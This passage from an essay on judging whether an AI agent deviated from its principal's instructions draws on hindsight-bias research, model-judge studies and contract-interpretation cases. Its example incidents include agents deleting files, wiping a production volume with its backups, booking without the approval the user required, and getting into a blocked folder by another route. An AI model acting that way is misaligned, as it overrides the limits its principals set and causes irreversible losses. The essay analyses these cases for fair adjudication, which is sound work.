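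The groups were small, and the students decided without discussing the case as a jury would. A trial also prompts people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting doesn't, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the gap would harm a defendant whatever its cause. It would also harm an agent accused of deviating, since that case begins with an accusation too.

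An adjudicator who sees only the case that went wrong also sees just one of the questions an AI agent would have had to ask, the one that would have helped. The manager could have answered "Delete all eleven?" in ten seconds, a small burden compared with losing a chart. But an agent that asked before every step of similar risk might interrupt her fifty times a day. A fair adjudicator would compare the burden of all those questions with the total harm they would have prevented.

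### Models as judges

Companies increasingly use one model to judge the work of another, but knowing the outcome can also distort a model's judgement. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases known from research on people, and found each bias in at least some of the models. In the same year, Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility with models, which showed much larger effects than people, according to Nakayashiki (2026) in *Lessons from Luck*. The models in both studies are now old, but Nakayashiki also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgements still shifted with hindsight when the models saw a patient's complete clinical timeline.

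Nakayashiki's own experiment, from October 2026, tested whether bad luck affects an agent's next choice. It did not ask models to judge earlier choices. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, and a log of several hundred runs showed that one was clearly more reliable. In the key condition, a scripted agent picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from an existing memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the full log and a report of the failure, and chose a tool for the next run.

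Models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they were given the lesson, but only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it, even though they still knew about the failure. The rate was also 0.4% when the lesson was written after a success. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another, so part of it may be a reasonable suspicion that the better tool had developed a fault. Six of the eleven models were clearly affected: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. The other five, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were little affected.

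An adjudicator can't infer from this that the second group would judge a deviation claim fairly. But the experiment suggests that commentary written after a failure can distort a verdict more than news of the failure alone. Agents and engineers both write a lot of it. An agent's note to itself that it "should have opened the drafts before deleting them" reads like an admission, but it may only record that the deletion ended badly.

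Earlier verdicts can have a similar effect on a model judge. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. They then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found either that some requirements were unmet or that all were met. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge otherwise got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. False reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success in four of the five sets of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

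In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A principal's complaint could easily have the same effect, because it is a confident claim that the agent failed, made by the person who ought to know what she wanted.

### Ignoring the outcome, imagining another, or never learning it

The simplest remedy is to tell the adjudicator to disregard the outcome. Fischhoff tried this by asking students to answer as if they hadn't known what happened. They still overrated the reported outcome by an average of 9.2 points, hardly better than the 10.8 without the instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that had failed in earlier research, including urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and warning them about the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025)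 describes hindsight bias as a failure to realise how far observing an event has changed one's view of the world. If that is right, people told to ignore the outcome have to remove an influence they haven't noticed.

Telling a model to ignore information can move its answer further from the one it would give without that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studied bias about race and gender, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It didn't test knowledge of outcomes, but its method would suit that well. Two models were given 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, first without the person's race or gender and then with them. The table gives the average distance from the first answer, made when the model really didn't know, under different instructions.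 Distance is in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A larger number means the model was worse at answering as if it didn't know.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
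| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version of the case below the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every intervention moved the answers further from the blind ones. Some reduced the average advantage of one group over another, so a company that checked only averages might have thought they worked. The last row matters most for anyone who prepares evidence, because the model had already read the original case when it was given a clean copy and told to consider only that copy.

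Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. A copy that never receives the information can't be influenced by it, and the models mostly accepted its answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, they used the tool in only 24% to 30% of cases, and even then they often left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender. The models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, are old, and newer ones may redact better. It is still sensible to have someone else do the redaction and check it before the judging model sees anything.

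Blinding isn't always possible. Anyone who might review the deletion of Yue's email has probably read about it. When adjudicators already know the outcome, it helps to make them consider how things might have gone otherwise, preferably in writing. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge warned a third group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) held the city liable, practically the same share as without the warning. Earlier experiments that did reduce the bias had required people to write down reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, so Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that makes jurors do this. On a deviation claim, a similar form could require the adjudicator to write, before giving a verdict, the best argument for the agent's reading and a short account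 of how the same act could have ended harmlessly.

Another option is to split the hearing, so that the adjudicator decides what the agent was allowed to do before hearing about the damage. Courts often decide liability separately from the amount of damages. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to go further and keep the accident from the jury, which they think might be the only way to remove the bias completely. But they acknowledge that jurors in a negligence trial will assume something went wrong. A company reviewing its own agents can do better, because it can give a run to an engineer on another team who has heard nothing about it. It can also hand over several runs at once without saying which one led to a complaint.

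### When the outcome is evidence

*Hindsight Evidence* argues against excluding outcomes altogether. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. The essay opens with Sherrod v. Berry (1988), in which a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat. A search found no weapon. Most of the judges on the appeals court thought the jury shouldn't learn this, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that the absence of a weapon could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description.

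Bayes' rule gives the weight that such evidence deserves. The adjudicator starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that deleting the drafts carried either a 1% or a 20% risk of serious loss, and that the adjudicator thinks these equally likely. Then a serious loss occurs. It was 20 times as probable under the higher risk, so the odds move from 1:1 to 20:1:

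P(20% risk, given the loss) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 95%

The adjudicator was right to move from 50% to 95% after one loss, but the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one such deletion in a hundred carries the higher risk, the same loss raises the probability of the higher risk from 1% to about 17%. A harmless result is much weaker evidence than a harmful one. It lowers that probability only from 50% to about 45%, so it is little reason to think the agent wasn't reckless.

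The 95% concerns only how risky the deletion was. The manager typed the same words in either case, so the loss can't help anyone decide what she meant by "old drafts". Baron and Hershey point out more generally that an outcome reveals nothing about how much a decision maker values each possible result. The loss also doesn't establish what the agent could have known. PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data, which proves that deleting that volume was extremely dangerous, but the adjudicator needs the log to determine whether the agent had any way to find out, before it sent the command, that the backups were on the same volume.

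Baron and Hershey consider outcomes most informative when the decision maker had information that the judge lacks, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. Many human defendants are in that position, but an AI agent usually leaves a log of what it read and which commands it ran. An adjudicator can therefore examine most of the agent's information directly and has less need to infer it from the damage.

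When logs are incomplete, however, the reasoning of the dissenters in Sherrod applies. If an agent reports that it moved the drafts to an archive, and both the folder and the archive are empty, the adjudicator should use that fact to establish that the agent deleted them. But the empty folder is not evidence of whether the instruction permitted deletion.

### Preparing a redacted case file

A redacted case file puts the adjudicator in roughly the agent's position just before the disputed act. It must omit the consequences but keep the record of the agent's work. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows why with a simulated customer-support desk. An agent that refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible sends the same final reply as one that did check. A model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults,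 depending on the type, but it flagged the faultless versions of the same runs equally often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 such faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs.

Deleting the sentence that reports the harm isn't enough to keep hindsight out of an incident summary. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares the patient summaries used in tests of medical AI, which people write after the diagnosis is known, with reconstructions of what the hospital had on record when the same 1,053 patients arrived. Models found the right diagnosis much more easily from the summaries, and removing the names of diseases didn't close the gap. The paper treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of it may have other causes. Still, someone who summarizes an incident also chooses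 what to mention, usually knowing how it ended.

The following procedure is a proposal based on these findings. It is meant for a company, a payment network or anyone else who can separate preparing a claim from deciding it.

1. Choose a preparer who won't decide the claim. The preparer will know the outcome, and so should select material by a fixed rule and not by what seems important. Both sides can then check the file for omissions.
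2. Establish what the agent did, using the outcome if the log leaves this unclear. In the example, the disputed act is the command that deleted the eleven drafts.
3. Stop the record immediately before that act. Include the instruction, the settings, earlier exchanges, the agent's notes and everything it had opened, in their original form. Add a plain list of what it could have opened but didn't, so that the adjudicator can consider whether it should have looked further.
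4. Remove whatever people or agents wrote after the act. This includes the complaint, the agent's apology, any lesson it saved, the severity label on the incident and the opinions of earlier reviewers. Check file names and dates as well, because a folder called "chart recovery" gives everything away.
5. Replace the complaint with a question that looks forward. The adjudicator might have to say which of several next steps the instruction permits: deleting all eleven drafts, moving them to an archive, opening each one first, or asking the manager. The agent's actual choice should appear among them without any mark.
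6. Mix in similar decisions that ended well, from the same run or from others. Otherwise the existence of the file is enough to suggest that something went wrong.
7. Ask someone who knows nothing about the incident to guess which of the decisions ended badly. If this reader keeps guessing right, look for the clue. It may be a stray trace of the outcome, which should come out, or a danger that was visible at the time, which has to stay.
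8. Have the adjudicator write down a verdict, with reasons and a degree of confidence, before seeing the rest. After that, the adjudicator may change the verdict only by naming a fact about what the agent did or had available that was missing from the file. The size of the loss isn't such a fact, although it will matter for compensation.

A model can adjudicate under the same rules if it starts in a fresh session and is given a copy of the folder or database as it was before the disputed act. If it can inspect the live system, it will soon discover that the drafts are missing, and may find the manager's attempts to get them back.

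The principal can't be blinded in this way because she already knows the outcome, and it may have changed what she remembers wanting. Her evidence therefore needs to be treated separately, but the adjudicator can still interpret her original words before hearing from her.

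## Reading the instruction in its context

The manager told her agent to delete the old drafts, and "old" has at least two readings. It could cover every file except the newest, or only the drafts whose contents had all gone into a later version. The agent did its job under the first reading, but under the second it should have opened the ninth draft, found the chart and kept the file. Courts have long chosen between readings of a document without relying on what its author says afterwards, and most of their method also applies to a prompt and its logs.

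*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes treating the goal a principal gives an AI system as a "contract", since the law has ways of dealing with what contracts leave unclear. Nay also argues that people can be franker with an AI system than with a business partner, because they aren't bargaining with it. This reason for frankness disappears in a dispute, when the principal wants compensation that the developer doesn't want to pay.

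### Text alone, or text in context

American courts disagree about how much evidence to consider when interpreting a contract. Textualist courts work mainly from the document. Under the plain meaning rule, a court that finds the words clear applies them without hearing evidence that the parties meant something else. The parol evidence rule concerns which terms the parties agreed to. Once they have put their final agreement in writing, neither can use earlier drafts or conversations to contradict it. Many contracts contain a merger clause, which states that the document replaces the parties' earlier discussions. Contextualist courts admit much more evidence, including negotiations, earlier dealings and the customs of the trade.

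In *Contract Interpretation Redux* (2010), Schwartz and Scott count 38 states as textualist, led by New York, and nine as contextualist, the most important being California. Other scholars classify some of those states the other way. Three English cases show more clearly why the choice between the two approaches matters.

In the late 1980s, financial advisers persuaded many elderly home owners to mortgage their houses and invest the money, and the home owners lost heavily. A compensation fund covered part of their losses, and in return they signed a form transferring their legal claims to the fund. The form let them keep "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that would reduce what they owed the building society. The words in brackets don't grammatically limit "any claim", so the home owners seemed to have kept the right to sue the building society for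 damages as well as the right to rescind, or undo, their mortgages. In *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that they had kept only the right to rescind.

Lord Hoffmann compared the wording to a lease banning "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". Nobody who simply meant all pets would write that, so something had probably gone wrong. The fund also had good reason to want the claims against the building society, which had money, unlike the failed advisers. Hoffmann held that, in general, a document means what it would convey to a reasonable person with the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties at the time. That background can even show that the parties used the wrong words. He made one exception for reasons of "practical policy", excluding the parties' negotiations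 and their statements of what they privately intended. Lord Lloyd dissented because he thought the majority had taken words out of the brackets and given them the opposite effect, which he called "creative interpretation".

Even Hoffmann's approach probably wouldn't extend PocketOS's rule against destructive "git commands" to the deletion of a storage volume. The rule would cover the deletion if his reasonable reader concluded that the author had meant destructive commands in general, but a ban limited to git makes sense as written, and nothing in its wording suggests a mistake.

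In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the UK Supreme Court kept much closer to the words. Some holiday chalet leases required tenants to pay a "proportionate part" of the landlord's costs, then gave a figure of £90 a year, rising by 10% every year. On a lease from 1980, that came to over £2,500 in 2015 and would pass £550,000 by 2072. The majority held that the tenants owed the fixed sum. Annual inflation had exceeded 10% for several years when many of the leases began, so both sides could have been gambling on it, and the court refused to judge what was commercially sensible by later events. Lord Carnwath, dissenting, thought the landlord's reading so improbable that only the clearest words could justify it. He would have treated the figure as a cap on each tenant's fair share.

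The ruling leaves some room for context. McCormick (2015) explains in *Arnold v Britton* that the less clear the words are, the more willing a court can be to depart from their natural meaning, but that it shouldn't look for drafting flaws to justify doing so.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Wood v. Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017) that context still mattered after *Arnold*, which some lawyers had seen as a retreat from it. Lord Hodge described textual and contextual reading as tools that suit different documents. Close reading of the text may be enough for a complex contract negotiated by professionals, while a brief or informal one may need more of its background. The judge tests each proposed reading against the rest of the document and its practical consequences, and can start with either the wording or the context.

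*Wood* concerned a seller's promise to cover losses from mis-selling insurance if those losses arose out of customers' claims or complaints. The company's own staff had discovered the mis-selling, and no customer had complained. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Wood*, the buyer also had broader warranties with a two-year time limit, which it had apparently missed. Those warranties made it more plausible that the parties meant the promise, which had no time limit, to be narrow, so the context supported the literal reading.

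### What extra context costs

Schwartz and Scott concede that a court is more likely to find the right meaning if it sees more evidence, but they object to the cost. They argue that business firms generally want courts to be right on average and won't pay for greater accuracy in each case. They would therefore give the court the contract, a dictionary and an account of what each side did, and exclude negotiations, custom, earlier agreements and even the parties' practice under the contract in dispute. The parties could opt for a broader inquiry.

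A narrow rule also makes it harder for someone to escape a bad deal by inventing a private meaning. Schwartz and Scott describe a buyer who promised to take "a minimum of 2000 units". If the buyer no longer wants them, it can claim that everyone in the industry treats a minimum as an estimate. Under a plain meaning rule, parties who really use the word that way have to say so in the contract.

Textualist courts are easier to predict, too. *Midstream Contract Interpretation* (Schwartz and Sepe, 2024) points out that two firms may go to court even when both would gain from a new deal, because they disagree about what the court will do. But Schwartz and Sepe think some context is unavoidable, especially when firms are developing a product together and can't specify their obligations at the start. Many tasks for agents are like this. Someone who asks for "a website for the bakery" will discover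 much of what she wants by looking at drafts.

A more worrying objection is that adjudicators may invent the context they need. Penningtons' *No Rainy Sky over the Gower Peninsula* describes the Chartbrook case, in which a trial judge and two appeal judges found a reading perfectly commercial, and the House of Lords then called it "arbitrary and irrational". If senior judges can disagree this much about what makes business sense, a model acting as judge can probably produce a plausible purpose for any instruction. The model should have to cite evidence in the record for each background fact it relies on.

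The case for a narrow reading is weaker for prompts than for commercial contracts. Businesses pay lawyers to draft carefully, whereas a user may dictate an instruction while boarding a train. It also doesn't help a user who has lost her only database that courts are right on average. A payment network that decides thousands of small disputes is closer to the firms Schwartz and Scott have in mind, and could sensibly settle most of them using the instruction's text and a few fixed fields.

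There is also little reason to exclude negotiations, as English law does. Earlier messages in the same session are easy to examine, and they are part of what the principal told the agent. Her private message to a colleague is different, because the agent never saw it. If she wrote to the agent, "ignore everything above, here is the full brief", that works much like a merger clause, and her earlier messages should lose most of their weight.

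An adjudicator can apply the courts' method to a prompt as follows:

1. Collect every instruction in force when the agent acted, and read the disputed words as part of the whole.
2. Write down each reading that the words could bear, including any that depends on an obvious slip.
3. Work out what each reading would have required the agent to do, and whether the principal could have had a reason to want that on the facts known at the time. An imprudent instruction is still an instruction.
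4. Examine the surrounding conduct, starting with what is closest to the disputed task.
5. If no reading is more convincing than the others, decide by the burden of proof.

### An order for the evidence

The fourth step can use a ranking from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have adopted with variations. Section 1-303 of New York's version, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), puts the express terms first, followed by three kinds of context. Each has a rough equivalent in an agent's record.

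| Evidence under the Code, strongest first | Equivalent in an agent's record | What it might be for the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | The current instruction | "Delete the old drafts" |
| Course of performance: repeated conduct under this agreement, which the other side knew about and accepted | Approvals given during the task | The agent deleted three drafts one at a time, reporting each, and the manager told it to carry on |
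| Course of dealing: conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties | Past sessions | For two earlier reports, the agent moved old drafts to an archive, and she was content |
| Usage of trade: a practice so regular in a place or line of work that people can expect it | Customary practice in the field | People in her business keep every version until the client has approved the report |

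The ranking applies only when the evidence conflicts. The Code first requires a court to read all four as consistent wherever that is reasonable. If the agent had always archived the manager's drafts when she asked it to delete them, "delete" could reasonably mean removing them from the folder while keeping them recoverable. But if she had typed "delete permanently, no copies", her instruction would be incompatible with archiving, and her words would prevail.

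Context can still matter when the words look clear. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, on an earlier version of the section, states that commercial context may explain and supplement "even the language of a formal or final writing".

It makes sense to prefer evidence close to the task, because people change their habits and some people in an industry ignore its customs, but other orders are possible. Johnson (2012), in *The Hierarchy That Wasn't There*, argues that the United Nations convention on international sales does not rank trade usage last. An adjudicator might give custom more weight when a beginner has relied on an agent to know the field. Someone filing her first tax return probably expects the agent to follow normal practice on everything she hasn't mentioned.

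Past sessions are weak evidence of what an agent should have understood if it begins each session with no memory. Under the Code, earlier dealings count only if they can fairly be regarded as giving both sides a common basis of understanding, and such an agent can't have learned anything from earlier sessions. The manager may not know that, especially if the product's advertising promised that it would remember her preferences. That promise would give her a good complaint about the product, but it wouldn't make the old sessions better evidence.

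### What counts as chicken

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960) is a good model for weighing all this evidence. A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a seller in New York. The larger birds, which weighed 2½ to 3 pounds, turned out to be stewing chicken. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying, while the seller argued that it meant any bird of the species that met the specifications. Judge Henry Friendly heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

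Dictionaries supported both meanings, so Friendly turned to the rest of the contract. The buyer pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, and concluded that the larger birds had to be young too. Friendly was unpersuaded, because an order for apples in two sizes doesn't require the same kind of apple in both. The contract also specified government inspection and grading, and the government's regulations listed "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl" as a class of chicken. That helped the seller, though the contract referred to those regulations only indirectly.

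The buyer then relied on the cables that led to the deal. They were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", supposedly because the German *Huhn* includes stewing birds. However, the seller's representative testified that he had asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens the buyer wanted and was told "any kind of chickens". He testified that he also asked whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and the go-between said yes. Friendly held that the buyer couldn't use its cable to the go-between as a dictionary and then disown the go-between's explanation of it.

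Schwartz and Sepe propose letting firms ask a court to interpret their contract before anyone breaches it, so that they can decide whether to continue. An AI agent can usually ask the person who wrote an instruction what she meant. Asking takes little effort, and her answer becomes part of the record.

The evidence of trade usage was weaker than it appeared. One of the buyer's witnesses said he would definitely take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own transactions he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. Another said the word excluded stewing chicken, yet when the seller requested chickens from his company, he asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens". Other witnesses used the word for every kind of chicken. The seller was also new to the poultry business, so the buyer had to prove either that the seller knew of the usage or that it was too well known to miss.

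The same comparison works on an agent's logs. Suppose a user claims that by "book" she only ever means "reserve without paying". If she wrote "hold this one for me" in past sessions whenever she wanted a reservation, that is evidence against her claim.

The price supported the same reading as the regulations. Young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, and stewing chickens cost the seller 30. The buyer had offered 33 and could not have expected the seller to take a loss on purpose. A budget can similarly help interpret a prompt, since someone who allows €150 a night for a hotel in Lyon is probably not asking for a suite.

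Finally, the seller argued that the buyer had let a second shipment leave after discovering what was in the first. Friendly gave this no weight in deciding what the word meant, because the buyer had protested immediately and kept protesting.

### When the evidence is even

Friendly found that the seller honestly believed "chicken" included stewing chicken, and that this belief matched one of the word's objective meanings. He did not decide that the word always includes stewing chicken. The buyer may have been just as sincere, but as the plaintiff it had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrower sense. It did not prove this, so the court dismissed the complaint.

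A principal who claims deviation normally bears the burden of proof, as the buyer did. If the manager's reading of "old drafts" and the agent's are equally well supported, her claim fails. An adjudicator could reasonably shift the burden if the developer was supposed to keep the logs and lost them, because she would otherwise bear the consequences of the developer's failure. In some contract cases, courts rule against whoever drafted the unclear words, but that rule is better kept for cases where the principal had formed no intention.

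Whoever records the verdict should write that the principal did not prove her reading, not that the instruction permitted the deletion. The difference matters if a later case involves the same wording but has better evidence. It also matters to engineers, who may want an agent to ask about any instruction ambiguous enough to leave the evidence evenly balanced.

### Instructions the user never read

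Agents often work under standing instructions from a settings file, a template or the company that built the product. The user may never have seen these instructions, even though they look like express terms and would therefore rank above everything else.

The compensation form in the *Investors* case came with a plain-English note telling home owners that they were giving up their rights against everyone else. Hoffmann thought the form governed, but he began by assuming that someone who read only the note would get an accurate account of the form. Similarly, a user might install a template described as "keeps your folders tidy and never loses a file" that contains a line telling the agent to remove anything outdated. On Hoffmann's approach, the adjudicator would try to interpret that line consistently with the description, perhaps as permission to archive outdated files rather than delete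 them.

This doesn't always give a clear answer. Lord Lloyd also imagined an ordinary home owner reading the papers, but his home owner read the note, then the form, and concluded that he had kept his claims against the building society. The adjudicator has to establish what this user actually saw, and the installation record may help.

### Instructions that dropped out of the agent's working history

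Contract law assumes that both sides have the same document. But after compaction, as in Summer Yue's case, the principal's screen may still show the whole conversation while the agent works from a summary.

The adjudicator should read the full conversation to decide what the principal instructed. The summary can later help explain why the agent departed from those instructions. It can't replace them the way a final contract replaces earlier drafts, because the principal never agreed to it. If the software had shown her the summary and asked for corrections, and she had confirmed it, there would be a stronger case that the summary had become the instruction. Even then, a busy person who approves two pages of notes hasn't clearly withdrawn an order that the notes omit.

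### What the agent was able to do

A technical permission determines which actions a system will accept from the agent. Authorisation is the principal's consent to an action for the current task. People often set permissions months before that task, for a different job, as with PocketOS's token, or accept whatever the software offers.

A permission is evidence of authorisation if the principal granted it for this task and knew what it allowed. When a coding agent displays a command to delete a named temporary folder and the user clicks "allow", the click is close to an express instruction. If she clicks "always allow", the software may accept every deletion from then on, but she has seen only one. An adjudicator should extend her consent to similar deletions, such as those of other temporary folders, but not to every deletion the software would accept. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence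 if she could see its limits when she signed it.

Refusals are usually more informative than permissions, because someone who blocks an agent from a folder has probably thought about that folder, while someone who leaves it open may never have considered it. If the agent finds another way into a blocked folder, the block is good evidence that the agent exceeded its authority, even if nobody mentioned the folder in the prompt.

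### Silence after an earlier overstep

Suppose the agent books a hotel room in Lyon without first showing it to the user who wanted to see her room before paying, and she doesn't object. A month later, she gives the same instruction for Nice, and the agent again books a room without showing her. The developer argues that she had accepted the practice.

Under the Code, a course of performance requires repeated occasions, knowledge of what the other side did and an opportunity to object, so one booking doesn't qualify. The trip to Nice is also a separate task, so the Lyon booking is at most evidence of earlier dealings, which can't override the express condition she has just repeated. She may have kept quiet in Lyon because the room was fine or because she couldn't get a refund.

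The developer's argument would be stronger if both cities had belonged to one long tour. Suppose the agent had paid for four rooms without showing them to her, told her each time that it had skipped that step, and received a cheerful request to move on to the next city. The Code allows a court to treat such conduct as evidence that a party has waived a term. The agent would then have some reason to think she no longer cared about seeing the fifth room. The wording of its reports would matter, because she couldn't learn from "Booked Lyon, €140" that the agent could still have waited for her approval.

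## Questioning the principal and the agent afterwards

When the adjudicator asks the manager about the deleted drafts, she says, "I never meant the ones with anything unique in them." Even if she is completely honest, she could be wrong about what she had in mind when she typed the instruction, because she now remembers it knowing that the chart is gone. Or she may be reporting a wish that she formed only when she saw the empty folder. The adjudicator can't tell which of these happened from her sincerity alone.

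### Remembering an earlier judgement

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did not know there would be a second questionnaire. After the trips, 116 of them tried to give the same numbers again. If they had forgotten a number, they were to give the one they would have chosen before the trip. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

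For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when two weeks separated the questionnaires and 84% when the gap was three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the answers, which predicts that a student who had given such an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61%. For events students believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Deviation claims are nearly always about something that did happen, so the figures for events students believed had happened are the relevant ones.

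Other students, who had made no predictions, tried to reconstruct what they would have said before the trips, and their answers were skewed in the same direction by about as much. Writing down a number beforehand therefore did little to help students remember it accurately. The written predictions still showed what students had originally said, which is a good reason to rely on records over later recollection.

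People seem to misremember their past wishes as well as their past predictions. Sharman and colleagues (2008) asked older adults twice which life-sustaining treatments they would want, and found that people who changed their choices often remembered the new choice as their original one. The manager could make both mistakes. If the danger to the chart now seems obvious, she may wrongly remember having foreseen it, and could then easily come to believe that she meant her instruction to allow for it. An adjudicator should therefore take her statement within days if possible, and give less weight to details that first appear months later.

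### Explaining a choice one never made

Adjudicators often try to test a claimed intention by asking for reasons. If the manager can explain in detail why she wanted to keep drafts with unique material, her account sounds more credible. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason to distrust this test.

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including every suspicion they mentioned later raised the figure to no more than 26%. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones,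 and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Participants might have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real.

Choosing between strangers' faces matters very little, and nobody in that experiment had to write anything down. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same trick in a task closer to work with AI. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one, as paid annotators do when they help to train models. For four of the twenty pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer, labelled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. They objected in 9% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the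 morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the one on the screen, so the earlier judgement still had some influence even when nobody objected. People also notice more swaps when they care about the subject. Wu cites earlier research in which they noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral and political attitudes. Jer Crane would have been very unlikely to accept a suggestion that he had asked for his production database to be deleted. Choice blindness is a greater risk with small decisions, such as whether to archive or delete a file, and most instructions to agents consist of small decisions.

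Because of this finding, the interviewer should also show the manager the exact words of her instruction. If the interviewer begins, "So you asked it to tidy up the superseded drafts", she may accept the paraphrase and offer good reasons for an instruction she never gave. The loose retellings of Summer Yue's order to wait show how quickly a paraphrase can replace the original.

### Wishes that the question creates

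A person can also give a sincere answer about a preference that didn't exist until somebody asked. Wu draws on the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who argued that people often form a preference while answering rather than recall one they already had. In their best-known demonstration, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one. But when asked how much they would sell each bet for, the same people put a higher price on the long shot. The two questions draw attention to different things, so it is difficult to say which bet they really prefer.

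The manager's answer could depend on the wording of the question in the same way. If she is asked "Should it have archived them or deleted them?", she will probably choose archiving, because the question mentions no drawback to it. If she is asked "Did you want to go on storing eleven superseded files?", she may say no. Both answers can be honest, and she may have held neither view when she gave the instruction.

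People can have intentions before anyone asks about them. Christiano's employer preferred oranges all along, and Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form very specific intentions. But the manager's statement is consistent with several possibilities. She may have thought about files with unique material at the time and meant to spare them. She may have meant every file but the newest, and misremember that now. Or she may never have considered the question.

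If the principal misremembers what she wanted, she did have an intention, and the agent carried it out. If she had never considered the question, even careful interviewing won't recover an answer, and the adjudicator needs a default rule. Treating a preference she formed later as one she held at the time would hold the agent to an instruction she had neither thought of nor written in the prompt.

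A few questions help to separate these histories. One is what she believed was in the folder. If she didn't know that the ninth draft held the only copy of the chart, she can't have intended an exception for that file, although she may have had a general intention not to lose anything the client needed. Another is whether she has applied the same rule elsewhere. Someone who has long wanted to keep unique material will probably have checked for it before deleting files herself, or complained when a colleague didn't. If the rule covers the lost chart and almost nothing else, she probably formed it after the loss.

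Sometimes questioning the principal afterwards cannot establish what the principal intended at the time. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss a similar problem with patients who lose the capacity to make decisions and later regain it. They write that nobody can be sure a patient's answer after recovering is the one the patient would have given beforehand.

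### How well other people reconstruct a wish

If the principal's memory is doubtful, investigators may ask people who know her. The manager's deputy may say, "She would never have wanted that." Medical researchers have measured how accurate such statements are, because doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

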